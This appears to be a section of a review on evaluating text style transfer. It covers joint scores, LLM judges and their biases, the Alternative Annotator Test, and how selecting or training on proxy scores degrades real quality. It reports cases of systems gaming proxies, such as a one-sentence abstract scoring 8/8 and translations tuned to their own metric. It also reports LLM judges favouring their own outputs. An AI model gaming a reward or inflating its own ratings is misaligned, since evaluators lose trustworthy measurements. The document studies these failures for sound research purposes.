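Krishna and colleagues built a system of this kind to test the scoring methods. For each informal or formal sentence, it either copied the input or returned a random sentence in the target style. They compared it with two real systems, UNMT and DLSM, and with human-written references. Scores in the table are out of 100, and similarity is measured against the reference.

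| System | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Geometric mean of averages | Average of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| Human references | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

The system that never rewrote anything scored slightly better than both real systems when each system's average scores were combined by geometric mean, but far worse when the scores for each output were multiplied and the products averaged. Only five of the 23 style-transfer papers that Krishna and colleagues reviewed combined the scores at all, and only three of those did so for each output.

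Combining the average scores with a different kind of mean has the same weakness, because it cannot show whether the same outputs achieve both qualities. Luo and colleagues reported both the geometric and the harmonic mean of style accuracy and BLEU. Both means penalise a system that is bad at one quality overall, and the harmonic mean is stricter. For example, a system that only retrieved existing sentences had an accuracy of 96.0 and a BLEU of 2.9, which gives a geometric mean of 16.7 and a harmonic mean of 5.7.

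Research on detoxification now uses a joint score. As Moskovskiy and colleagues describe it, the evaluator multiplies each output's non-toxicity, similarity to the source and fluency, then averages the products. Copying a toxic sentence gives a similarity of 1 but a low non-toxicity, so the product is low. The evaluator measures fluency by comparing the output's character sequences with a reference text, because suitable fluency classifiers had not been available in every language. Moskovskiy and colleagues call this a coarse approximation that may lower the joint score.

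A joint score can't correct a faulty component. The toy classifier gives the faithful rewrite 0.65 and the altered one 0.98, and their cosines from the earlier example are 0.80 and 0.90. If the evaluator multiplies each classifier score by the matching cosine, the faithful rewrite gets 0.52 and the one with the wrong hour scores higher, at 0.88.

The range of each component also affects how much it influences the product. If an encoder gives nearly every output a cosine between 0.85 and 0.95, content can change the product by only about 12%, while a style probability that ranges from 0.1 to 1 can change it tenfold. Style will then determine almost every comparison, even if the evaluator meant to weight the two qualities equally. Calibrating each component to a human scale before multiplying reduces this imbalance, and learned ensembles go further by fitting the weights to human ratings.

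## Is a prompted language model a better proxy?

An LLM judge needs no labelled training texts, only a prompt that describes what to rate. Its ratings often agree with human ratings better than a classifier, cosine similarity or perplexity does, but not for every quality or in every language. A judge can also have high average agreement with people and still miss nearly all the failures.

### Setting up a judge

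For the train message, an evaluator could prompt the model with: "A system had to make the first message more formal. Leaving formality aside, does the second message give the same information? Answer with a number from 1 (most of it is lost) to 5 (all of it is there)." The two messages follow, and a short program extracts the number from the reply.

Unlike cosine similarity, the judge can use the first sentence of that prompt, so in principle it can accept "approximately" and penalise "nine". A prompted Llama 3 did this well on errors that Pauli and colleagues constructed for the purpose.

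That prompt is pointwise, meaning that the model scores one output at a time. A pairwise prompt has the model choose the better of two outputs, which can take far more judgements. For ten systems, pointwise scoring takes ten judgements per source text, while comparing every pair takes 45, or 90 if the model sees each pair in both orders.

A judge that answers with one whole number cannot separate outputs that both deserve roughly a 4. If the evaluator has access to the model's token probabilities, a finer score is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities:

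score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Suppose the model gives one output a 4 with probability 0.60, a 5 with 0.35 and a 3 with 0.05. It gives another a 4 with probability 0.60, a 3 with 0.30 and a 2 with 0.10. The most probable score is 4 for both, but the averages weighted by probability are 4.3 and 3.5.

Without the probabilities, an evaluator can run the same prompt several times and average the answers, though this does not remove systematic errors. A prompt ensemble averages the answers to different wordings of the question. The evaluator first converts the answers to a common scale from 0 to 1, so a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.75.

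### First results on Yelp reviews

In *Text Style Transfer Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2024) tested language models as judges on 732 of the Yelp rewrites that Mir and colleagues' raters had scored. They wrote 11 prompts for each quality, none with worked examples, and averaged the answers. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

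| Score | Style strength | Content preservation | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional score | 0.50 (BERT classifier) | 0.42 (METEOR) | 0.23 (perplexity) |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The large models were far better than perplexity at measuring fluency. Only InstructGPT beat the classifiers on style, and no judge beat simple word matching on content.

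The prompts may explain the weak result for content. The content prompt that agreed best with human judgements used a scale from "completely different topic" to "identical topic", so a rewrite with a wrong hour would deserve full marks. It also didn't tell the model to ignore sentiment. The best style prompt asked how different the two styles were without naming the style the system was supposed to produce. The prompts therefore made little use of a language model's main advantage over cosine similarity, which is that it can be told what to judge.

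Small changes in a prompt's wording had large effects. When one prompt called the sentences "A" and "B" instead of "S1" and "S2", Falcon returned few usable answers. Ostheimer and colleagues excluded unusable answers, so a correlation may cover only some of the texts. For InstructGPT and Falcon, the ensemble of prompts agreed with people better than any single prompt did on style and content. The ensemble is also the safer choice for an evaluator who has no human ratings for choosing the best prompt.

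Later models did much better on style, as GPT-4 did in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues.

### Detoxification in nine languages

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison for style transfer. Twenty systems had rewritten toxic sentences in nine languages, with 100 source sentences in each language. For 16,600 pairs of source and output, native speakers judged whether the output was fluent, whether it kept the meaning, and which text was more toxic.

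The judges were compared with strong alternatives, because the other scores used human-written reference texts. The fluency score was XCOMET-lite, a translation score that takes in the source, the output and the reference. The content score combined two cosine similarities, one between output and source and one between output and reference. The toxicity score compared a classifier's probabilities for all three texts, giving 0 to an output more toxic than its source and 1 to an output at least as neutral as the reference.

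The judges had instructions and a few worked examples, but no references. One example for content pairs an obscene question with a milder version and labels them as having the same meaning, which shows the model that it should disregard the insult.

The table lists the languages in which Protasov and colleagues name a winner, by Spearman correlation with the human judgements.

| Quality | A prompted judge agreed better with people | The score with references agreed better |
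|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Amharic, Arabic, English, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Ukrainian | Chinese |
| Content preservation | English, Russian, Spanish | Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German, Hindi |
| Fluency | Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Ukrainian | Amharic, Chinese, English |

For toxicity, the judges agreed with people better than the reference-based scores did in almost every language, despite having less information. For content, they did so in only three languages, so references still helped where they existed. When the researchers multiplied the three scores for each output, the product of the reference-based scores agreed better with people than any judge did, except in Russian and Spanish. A mixed score, with GPT-4.1-mini for toxicity and XCOMET-lite for the rest, improved the correlation with human ratings in five languages.

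Nearly all the judges clearly beat the classifier-based toxicity score in Russian on the first dataset, but the score beat both judges compared on a second dataset, with 15 systems and 875 Russian sentences. The better proxy can therefore change with the texts and systems, even when the task and language stay the same.

Developers can also fine-tune a judge by training it further on human ratings. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on 12,279 rated pairs and tested it on 4,320. In most languages, its scores agreed with human ratings of content and toxicity better than those of the prompted models did, though several of those models were much larger.

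Part of that gain may not carry over to new text. Protasov and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the outputs of 14 systems and tested it on those of the other six. All the systems had rewritten the same sentences, so the model could learn which sentences are hard to detoxify.

Fine-tuning for fluency failed because the models learned to answer "fluent" every time. That answer would be right for 92% of the training pairs (11,295 positive, 984 negative) but would miss every negative pair. The prompted models also did poorly, with correlations below 0.35 in every language, and Dementieva and colleagues considered none of them suitable for judging fluency. The labels recorded whether an output was less fluent than its source, whereas the prompt in the nine-language study shows only the output. This mismatch and the shortage of outputs that were not fluent may have lowered the correlations.

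### Known biases and how to measure them

A pairwise judge may favour the text in a certain position. To measure this, the evaluator asks about every pair in both orders. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the judge picks the same text both times for 80 pairs, the text in first place both times for 15, and the text in second place both times for 5. The verdict changed with the order for 20 of the 100 pairs, even though the judge picked the first text in only 110 of 200 answers, or 55%. A common remedy is to count those 20 pairs as ties. Some of the changes may be random, so the evaluator also needs to repeat some pairs in the same order to see how often the verdict changes anyway.

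A preference for long texts is harder to isolate in style transfer, because a good formal rewrite is often longer than its source. For example, the faithful rewrite of the train message has 21 words and the source has 12. A correlation between the judge's scores and length is therefore weak evidence of such a preference. The evaluator can test for it better by subtracting the human rating from the judge's score for each output and checking whether the difference grows with length. If it does, the evaluator can compare outputs of similar length or correct the scores for length.

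Language models also tend to favour their own output, as *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) notes. Human ratings are again needed to measure this bias, since a model's own rewrites may be better than another model's. Suppose a judge gives an average of 4.4 to its own rewrites and 3.9 to another model's, while people give 4.1 and 4.0. The judge overrates its own rewrites by 0.3 points and underrates the other model's by 0.1, so the bias is 0.4 points. The usual remedy is to use a judge from a different developer or a panel of several judges.

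A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of outputs, the majority is wrong on 10.4% when their errors are independent, but still on 20% when they are all wrong on the same outputs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found errors closer to the second case. Three LLM judges each assessed 84 cases that a cheaper type of model had got wrong with high confidence. Of their 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, compared with about 121 expected. One possible explanation is that the criterion and the text clearly support one answer, so every judge gives it even though the human label differs.

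Educational researchers have long studied two other faults in human examiners, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies their methods to LLM judges of essays. Severity is a tendency to mark everything low. It leaves correlations unchanged but makes a fixed cut-off too strict. In a halo effect, the impression of one quality affects the scores for others. For example, a judge might give the altered rewrite a 4 for content because its style is polished. A halo is likely if a judge's style and content scores correlate much more strongly than people's do. Using a separate prompt for each quality, as in the Yelp and detoxification studies, may reduce it.

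Results can depend heavily on the prompt. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, added four worked examples to their prompts. On ratings of summaries, this raised GPT-4o-mini's correlation with human ratings from 0.49 to 0.60. On ratings of emotional support for queer teenagers, the same change lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 65% to 55%. Asking models to reason step by step made the results worse in 45% of cases, and combining models and prompts by majority vote did no better than adding examples. Each of these techniques therefore needs to be checked on the task before it is used. The check also has to be repeated when the model changes, as MagicSchool found.

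### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues propose a yes-or-no test of whether a judge is good enough to replace human raters, a question a correlation doesn't settle. The test compares the judge with each human rater, using the other raters as the standard.

Suppose three people and a judge each say whether 100 rewrites kept their meaning. The test has five steps.

1. Leave out one rater. For each rewrite, calculate the share of the remaining raters who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the rater left out. For numerical ratings, the test uses the typical distance from the other ratings instead.
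2. Count how often the judge does at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both. The resulting shares are the two advantage probabilities.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the rater's probability, because people cost more than a judge. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
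4. Test whether the judge's probability is significantly higher than the reduced one. With d for the rater's probability minus the judge's, s for the standard deviation of that difference over single texts and n for the number of texts, the test statistic is t = (d − ε) / (s / √n). A strongly negative t favours the judge.
5. Repeat the steps for every rater, correct for the number of tests, and count the raters whom the judge beats. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

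In the example, the judge's verdict contradicts all three raters on 10 rewrites. On 26 others, one rater disagrees with the other two and the judge's verdict matches the majority. The dissenting rater is rater 1 in 14 cases, rater 2 in 9 and rater 3 in 3. The three raters and the judge all score the remaining 64 rewrites as ties.

| Rater left out | Judge closer | Rater closer | Ties | Judge's probability | Rater's probability | p-value, ε = 0.1 | p-value, ε = 0.2 |
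|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 81 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.021 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 87 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.200 | below 0.001 |

For rater 1, d is −0.04 and s is 0.49, so with an allowance of 0.1, t is −0.14 / 0.049, or −2.9. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure corrects for several tests by limiting the expected share of false wins. With three raters, it counts one win if the smallest p-value is at most 0.009, two if the two smallest are at most 0.018, and three if all are at most 0.027. At an allowance of 0.1, the judge beats only rater 1 and fails. At 0.2, it beats all three and passes, even though rater 3 agreed with the others more often than the judge did.

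The average advantage probability is the mean of the judge's three probabilities, here 0.90. Calderon and colleagues recommend it for comparing judges because it doesn't depend on the allowance. A judge that always gave the majority's answer would score 1.

### What a pass means

Passing the test is evidence that the judge represents the group about as well as another rater of the same kind would, after the allowance for cost. This evidence applies only to the quality and prompt tested, and to texts like those in the sample. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) points out that the test measures alignment with the human group rather than correctness.

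It also doesn't show that the judge can find failures. The judge in the example could be a program that always answers "kept" and so never finds a rewrite that lost its meaning. Suppose all three raters said "kept" for 60 rewrites and "lost" for 10, only one said "lost" for 26, and only one said "kept" for 4. The program would then produce exactly the counts in the table and pass with the allowance for experts.

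A result from Calderon and colleagues suggests that this problem occurs in practice. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, the small model Mistral had a correlation of 0.12 with people but the highest average advantage probability of the six models, 0.62. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 and a probability of 0.48. The researchers attribute the reversal partly to the uneven spread of the ratings, and they offer a variant of the test for such data. Evaluators can also report the judge's recall on the texts that people rejected. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* likewise focuses on the items whose labels people reject rather than overall agreement. It argues that a model that follows the intended labels more closely than people do will not reveal where people disagree with those labels.

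On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed the test with some form of prompt. But on SummEval, most models passed for coherence and relevance and failed for fluency and for consistency, the quality closest to content preservation. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, found that the result depends more on the dataset than on the choice of judge or prompt, so a judge needs validating for each task.

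The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 texts. With an allowance of 0.1, the best judge typically needed 100 to 150 texts to pass. When raters disagree a lot, a judge is unlikely to pass however many texts there are, because the standard is unclear.

### Which people does the judge agree with?

Whether a language model appears to be a good proxy for human judgement can depend on who the human raters are. SummEval has two sets of ratings for the same 1,600 summaries, one from three experts and one from five crowd workers. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. The gap remained with a judge 64 times as large.

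The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's scores did. Carelessness among the crowd workers is an unlikely explanation, because their average ratings were reliable. The two groups seem to have judged different things, each consistently. High reliability therefore doesn't show that a panel is the right one. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine annotators rated 300 responses, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters. Noise in the ratings can hardly explain a large gap between a judge and that panel, but another panel might still have given different ratings.

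### When few texts have more than one rating

To save money, researchers often have one person rate each text. Agreement with a judge is then hard to interpret. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the judge is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78%

of the texts. If the raters were right 90% of the time and the judge 85%, they would also agree on 78%. Single ratings cannot show which of the two is more accurate.

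Texts with two human ratings can show whether a prompted language model is more accurate than a single human rater. Two raters who are each right 85% of the time will agree on 74.5% of texts, and two who are right 90% of the time will agree on 82%. If the model agrees with people on 78%, it is better than a single rater in the first case and worse in the second. With 30 texts rated twice, the estimate of human agreement has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, which is too wide to separate the two cases. With 300 such texts, the margin is about 5 points.

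The Alternative Annotator Test has a related difficulty because it runs a separate comparison for each rater, using only the texts that person rated. If 60 crowd workers share 300 texts, with three workers per text, each worker rates 15 texts on average, half of the 30 that the t-test needs.

*AltRA-Test* avoids this by testing the panel as a whole. It compares agreement in an all-human panel with agreement in a panel where the judge supplies some of the ratings. The judge passes if agreement in the mixed panel is no more than a set margin below that of the all-human panel. For example, if human agreement is 0.60 and the margin is 0.05, the data must rule out a mixed-panel agreement below 0.55. No group of raters needs to rate an identical set of texts, but some texts need ratings from more than one person.

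In simulations, this test accepted more of the judges that deserved to pass than earlier tests did, and it wrongly accepted others at the same rate. About 100 rated texts were often enough. Like any test based on agreement, it cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the raters.

### Choosing texts for the test

Researchers sometimes test a judge only on texts where raters disagreed, since these seem the hardest. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that this can make the judge look better than it is. Selecting texts on which people disagree lowers the measured agreement between those people, but the selection doesn't take the judge's disagreements into account. The study treated each human rater in turn as the judge and found that even a person can appear to beat the panel this way.

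*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends drawing the texts for human rating at random. It also warns against adjusting a prompt on the texts used to measure the judge's error, even if that only means reading a few disagreements and changing a sentence. Setting some rated texts aside for writing the prompt, before anyone looks at the data, avoids this problem.

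## What happens when systems are chosen or trained by the proxy?

A proxy's correlation with human ratings is measured on the outputs that people rated. It may not hold when developers select outputs by proxy score or train a system to raise that score, because both change the outputs being scored. The proxy score can then keep rising while human ratings level off or fall.

### Keeping the best of n outputs

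The simplest way to optimise a proxy is best-of-n selection. The system generates n outputs for one source text, and a program keeps the output with the highest proxy score.

Suppose a system returns the copy of the train message 50% of the time, the faithful rewrite 45% of the time and the altered rewrite 5% of the time. People give them overall ratings of 2, 5 and 1, while the toy formality classifier scores them 0.08, 0.65 and 0.98. Without selection, the classifier's Pearson correlation with the ratings is 0.69, which would look fairly good in a validation study.

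The program keeps the altered rewrite whenever it appears among the n outputs, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. It keeps the copy only if all n outputs are copies, which happens with probability 0.5ⁿ.

| Outputs generated (n) | Altered rewrite kept | Average classifier score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.38 | 3.30 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.54 | 3.86 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.68 | 4.07 |
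| 8 | 34% | 0.76 | 3.64 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.83 | 2.76 |
| 64 | 96% | 0.97 | 1.15 |

Selection helps at first because it removes the copies. Above n = 4, it mostly replaces faithful rewrites with altered ones. Among the outputs kept at n = 16, the correlation is almost −1.

If human rating and proxy score were linearly related, the expected gain in rating would be r times the gain in score, both in standard deviations. That rule predicts a rating of about 4.9 at n = 16, but the average is 2.76. The altered rewrite was too rare to lower the original correlation much, but it has the highest classifier score, so strong selection picks it.

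Selecting by a proxy lowers human ratings when some kinds of bad output score higher than good ones. If there were no such outputs and the proxy's errors were random, human ratings would keep rising, though more slowly than the proxy score.

Training on the proxy can go further than choosing systems by it, because training can make rare outputs common and produce kinds of output that were in no validation sample. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) describes a system that learns from two rewards. One is highest when a style classifier predicts the requested intensity, and the other rewards vocabulary typical of the style. With rewards like these, an output can score well on the classifier without satisfying readers, as when Pang and Gimpel's classifier accuracy was highest on nonsense.

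*ACTG-ARL* (2025) gives an example from generating scientific abstracts. The reward checked separately whether an abstract matched each requested property, such as the research area, organism and sample size. After training, one output was a single short sentence that mentioned all the requested properties. It scored 8 out of 8, although it had neither the length nor the style of an abstract.

### The argument against reference-free scores

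Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that this problem is built into reference-free evaluation. A translation system scores each possible output y for a source x and searches for the y with the highest score. A reference-free proxy also scores y given x, so it can serve as a translation system itself, and no other system can get a higher score from the proxy. A reference-based score can't be used directly in this way, because the system does not have the reference when it translates.

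They tested three proxies. Prism-src is the average log-probability of a translation under a multilingual translation model. COMET-QE is a model trained on human ratings to predict translation quality. They used QuestEval, the question-based score, on summaries.

The researchers used a different method to optimise outputs for each measure. For Prism-src, they had its own model translate the source. For COMET-QE, they generated candidates with another system and kept the highest-scoring one. For QuestEval, they built a summary by repeatedly adding the sentence from the document that raised the score most.

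In every comparison, the optimised outputs scored higher than those of all existing systems. On German–English, they scored 0.478 on COMET-QE, compared with 0.347 for the best competition entry. But they were often average or worse on reference-based metrics. On one of the two summary datasets, the summaries optimised for QuestEval were among the worst by ROUGE.

One German sentence said that a man was not ill but had a bad hangover. The word for "hangover", *Kater*, also means "tomcat", and in the optimised translation he had a "powerful cat". That translation scored higher on Prism-src (−0.4) than the correct human translation (−1.6).

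Human writing often scored below the output of ordinary systems as well. On German–English, only one system had a lower Prism-src score than the human translations, and nearly all the summarisation systems scored higher than the human summaries on QuestEval. The problem was smaller for COMET-QE, perhaps because its training data included ratings of human translations.

Deutsch and colleagues also used each proxy's optimised outputs as "pseudo-references". They scored every system by how similar its outputs were to these texts, then correlated those scores with the proxy's own. The average system-level correlations were 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. They conclude that such a proxy mostly measures similarity to its own best output, so it will penalise a system that is better than the model behind it. They recommend collecting references where possible and using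 reference-free scores only to diagnose how systems behave.

### Replies to the argument

Deutsch and colleagues did not have people rate the optimised outputs because they considered new ratings too expensive. They relied instead on reference-based scores, which can themselves penalise good but unusual wording. The correlations with pseudo-references could also have another explanation. If a pseudo-reference is a fairly good translation, better systems will tend to produce similar translations, so any sound proxy will correlate with similarity to the pseudo-reference.

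Agrawal and others (2021) found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems too high when their outputs resembled its own. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists, but that the earlier study did not find that it harmed the rankings. This is a considerable concession, since most evaluators want rankings.

The logical argument also applies to human ratings. A bilingual person who rates translations without a reference is also judging a translation y given its source x, and a system could be optimised for that person's ratings. The danger therefore comes from errors in the score, not from the missing reference alone. Systems can also optimise for metrics that use references. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a system uses its own candidates as stand-in references and chooses the one with the highest average score against the rest.

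Moderate optimisation can help, as it did in the worked example up to n = 4. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports a human study in which choosing among candidates with a quality score usually gave better translations than taking the most probable one. But the system with the best score wasn't always the one people judged best. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) surveys the use of reference-free scores in evaluation and for other purposes.

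### Learned scores that track length and copying

A proxy can agree with people because it tracks a simple feature that happens to correlate with quality in the sample. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) call such a feature a spurious correlate in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*. It correlates with human ratings in the usual test data but not in data that researchers build to separate the two.

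They first studied faithfulness, meaning whether a summary is consistent with its article. A summary that copies long passages is usually faithful, so they measured "density", the average length of the copied passages. They compared it with two learned scores, FactCC and DAE, on the outputs of 16 systems. Density agreed with human ratings about as well as DAE and significantly better than FactCC. Both learned scores correlated more strongly with density (0.59 for FactCC and 0.76 for DAE) than with human ratings (0.36 and 0.38).

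Results were similar for length and perplexity in chatbot replies. On one of three datasets, a simple combination of the two agreed with human judgements significantly better than every learned score did. On that dataset, the learned score USL-H correlated more strongly with length (0.359) than with human judgements (0.318).

These correlations don't prove that the learned scores rely on copying or length, because a perfect faithfulness score would also correlate with copying if copied summaries were more faithful. Comparing similar systems gives better evidence. Durmus and colleagues picked out the systems that were faithful but copied little, the kind that developers were trying to build. The table shows how often each score ranked two systems in the same order as people did.

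| Score | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC rebuilt on a newer model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The rebuilt version with adversarial training | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Among the faithful systems that copied little, every score except the last did worse than guessing. A developer whose system had reached this group could no longer use those scores to improve it.

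The last row shows the results of the researchers' fix. They added a second component to the network to predict density from the network's internal representation of a summary. During training, they adjusted the representation to make this prediction fail while keeping it useful for predicting faithfulness. The score's correlation with density fell to 0.28, and its accuracy among the faithful systems was more than double that of the same model without the fix.

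Still, 59.2% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The repair also requires researchers to know which shortcut to remove, and the evidence for its effect on rankings comes from one dataset of 16 systems. A system trained on the repaired score might learn another shortcut.

### Detoxifying a language model

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to make a 1.4-billion-parameter language model produce less toxic text. Before and after optimisation, they compared human ratings with toxicity scores from Perspective API, a widely used classifier trained on online comments.

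They used three methods. The first removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data. The second was a form of best-of-n selection, in which the model generated up to four continuations of a prompt and a separate classifier rejected toxic ones. The third, PPLM, adjusted the model's internal state during generation to make toxic text less likely.

The researchers generated 25 continuations for each non-toxic prompt and scored them automatically with Perspective. The share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 fell from 44% for the original model to 1% with all three methods. At least three people also rated each text in smaller samples of about 300 texts per version of the model.

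| Version of the model | Prompts with a continuation scored as toxic | Spearman's ρ between Perspective and people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44% | 0.49 |
| PPLM | 25% | 0.59 |
| Strictest training filter | 17% | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 5% | 0.35 |
| Both filters | 1% | 0.17 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 1% | 0.49 |

People's average toxicity ratings also fell, broadly in line with the classifier scores, so the optimisation partly worked. People and the classifier disagreed about the texts that still had high scores. After strong detoxification, people considered most of the texts that the classifier rated as probably toxic to be harmless.

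Some of this would happen with any imperfect classifier once real failures become rare. But the remaining errors also had a pattern, with the word "gay" appearing in 4.1% of the original model's flagged texts and 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. One researcher checked 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives and 34% unclear.

The correlations did not always fall. They were higher with PPLM alone and unchanged with all three methods together, although the last sample had only three texts in the highest band of scores. Optimising against a classifier therefore doesn't lower its agreement with people by a predictable amount.

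The strictest training filter kept only 22% of the original documents, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as one with a third of its parameters. The original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the models trained on filtered documents did worse on text about women than on text about men. Their predictions also worsened more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English.

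The classifier could not detect this drawback and was misleading about the two dialects. With the strictest training filter, the classifier flagged at least one continuation for 22% of the prompts in African-American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. People gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the margin of error.

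*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) similarly found that detoxified models became worse at continuing text in African-American English and avoided mentioning minorities, because the toxicity data linked both with toxic language.

### Baselines that should score badly

Before optimising anything, evaluators can look for such weaknesses by scoring obviously useless outputs, such as a copy of the source or the source with style words added. Pauli and colleagues cite a 2020 study which found that adding style words to the source can game the evaluation of style transfer.

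For the train message, the second baseline could be "Apologies owing shall approximately hey, my train broke down so i'll be there around 6, sorry!" The four added words raise the toy classifier's sum from −2.4 to 1.6, which gives a probability of 0.83. Twelve of the sixteen words come from the source, so the overlap is 75%.

| Output | Classifier | Overlap with source | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
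| Copy | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Copy with style words | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Faithful rewrite | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Altered rewrite | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Multiplying the scores for each output exposes the plain copy but not the copy with added words, which scores five times as high as the faithful rewrite. A fluency score would probably catch this clumsy version, but not one that added a natural phrase such as "my apologies".

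Durmus and colleagues suggest checking whether a score trained on human ratings agrees with people more closely than simple features such as length, perplexity and copying do. A score that does no better than length hasn't been shown to measure anything else. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because each feature covers only one known shortcut.

### When one score both selects and grades

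Translation researchers now face the problem regularly because many systems use quality scores to select their outputs. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for cases where developers train a system or select its outputs with the same score they use to evaluate it, or a related one.

One model generated 20 candidate translations for each sentence, and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding selected among them. The table shows results for English–Chinese, where the effects were strongest. COMET and BLEURT are learned scores that compare a translation with a reference.

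| Method of selection | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 |

Each learned score rose when it was used for selection and fell slightly when the other was used. A gain of over one COMET point would normally mean that people agree more than 90% of the time, according to curves that relate score differences to human preferences. Pombal and colleagues warn that this figure is probably too high here, because the curves were fitted to ordinary differences between systems.

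In the 2024 WMT competition, the system Tower-v2 used COMET to choose its translations. It came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic scores, but not by human judgement. The following year, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that select outputs by score, and said that a human ranking would replace it.

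LLM judges have the same weakness. On Chinese–English, using the judge Prometheus 2 for selection raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78. Interference was milder when a metric was used only to select training data. Models trained on selected data scored highest on the metric used to select it, but they also beat a model trained on random data on most other metrics.

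### Recent evidence from style control

Activation steering changes a language model's style during generation without retraining it. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) averaged the model's internal activations over texts that express an emotion and subtracted the average for other texts. They added this vector, multiplied by a strength λ, to the activations during generation. A classifier and 190 people judged the generated texts at eight values of λ from 0 to 0.35.

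For joy, the average human rating rose from 2.57 out of 7 without steering to 4.63 at a strength of 0.30, then fell to 3.83 at 0.35, where the classifier's score was close to its maximum. For anger, people's ratings rose from 0.91 to 3.10, while the classifier's score reached only about 0.2 out of 1. With anger, disgust, fear and surprise, the text also became harder to understand at strengths above roughly 0.15 to 0.2, which an emotion classifier isn't designed to detect.

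The average correlation between the classifier's scores and people's scores was still 0.776. It was calculated from the mean scores at the eight strengths, so it mainly reflects that both tend to rise with more steering. An engineer who chose the strength with the highest classifier score could pick one that people like less.

Agreement can also depend on the direction of steering. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two researchers checked an LLM judge's labels on 100 texts. They agreed with 99% of its "formal" labels but only 55% of its "informal" ones. They saw the judge's answers before giving their own, which may have raised agreement.

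Reranking, or choosing among several candidate outputs, did not help in the human evaluation of *HyperStyler* (2026). The systems imitated particular authors, and people judged whether the output or its source was closer to the author's style. Reranking lowered the style score from 0.59 to 0.51 for one system and from 0.61 to 0.58 for another, though the second difference could easily be due to chance.

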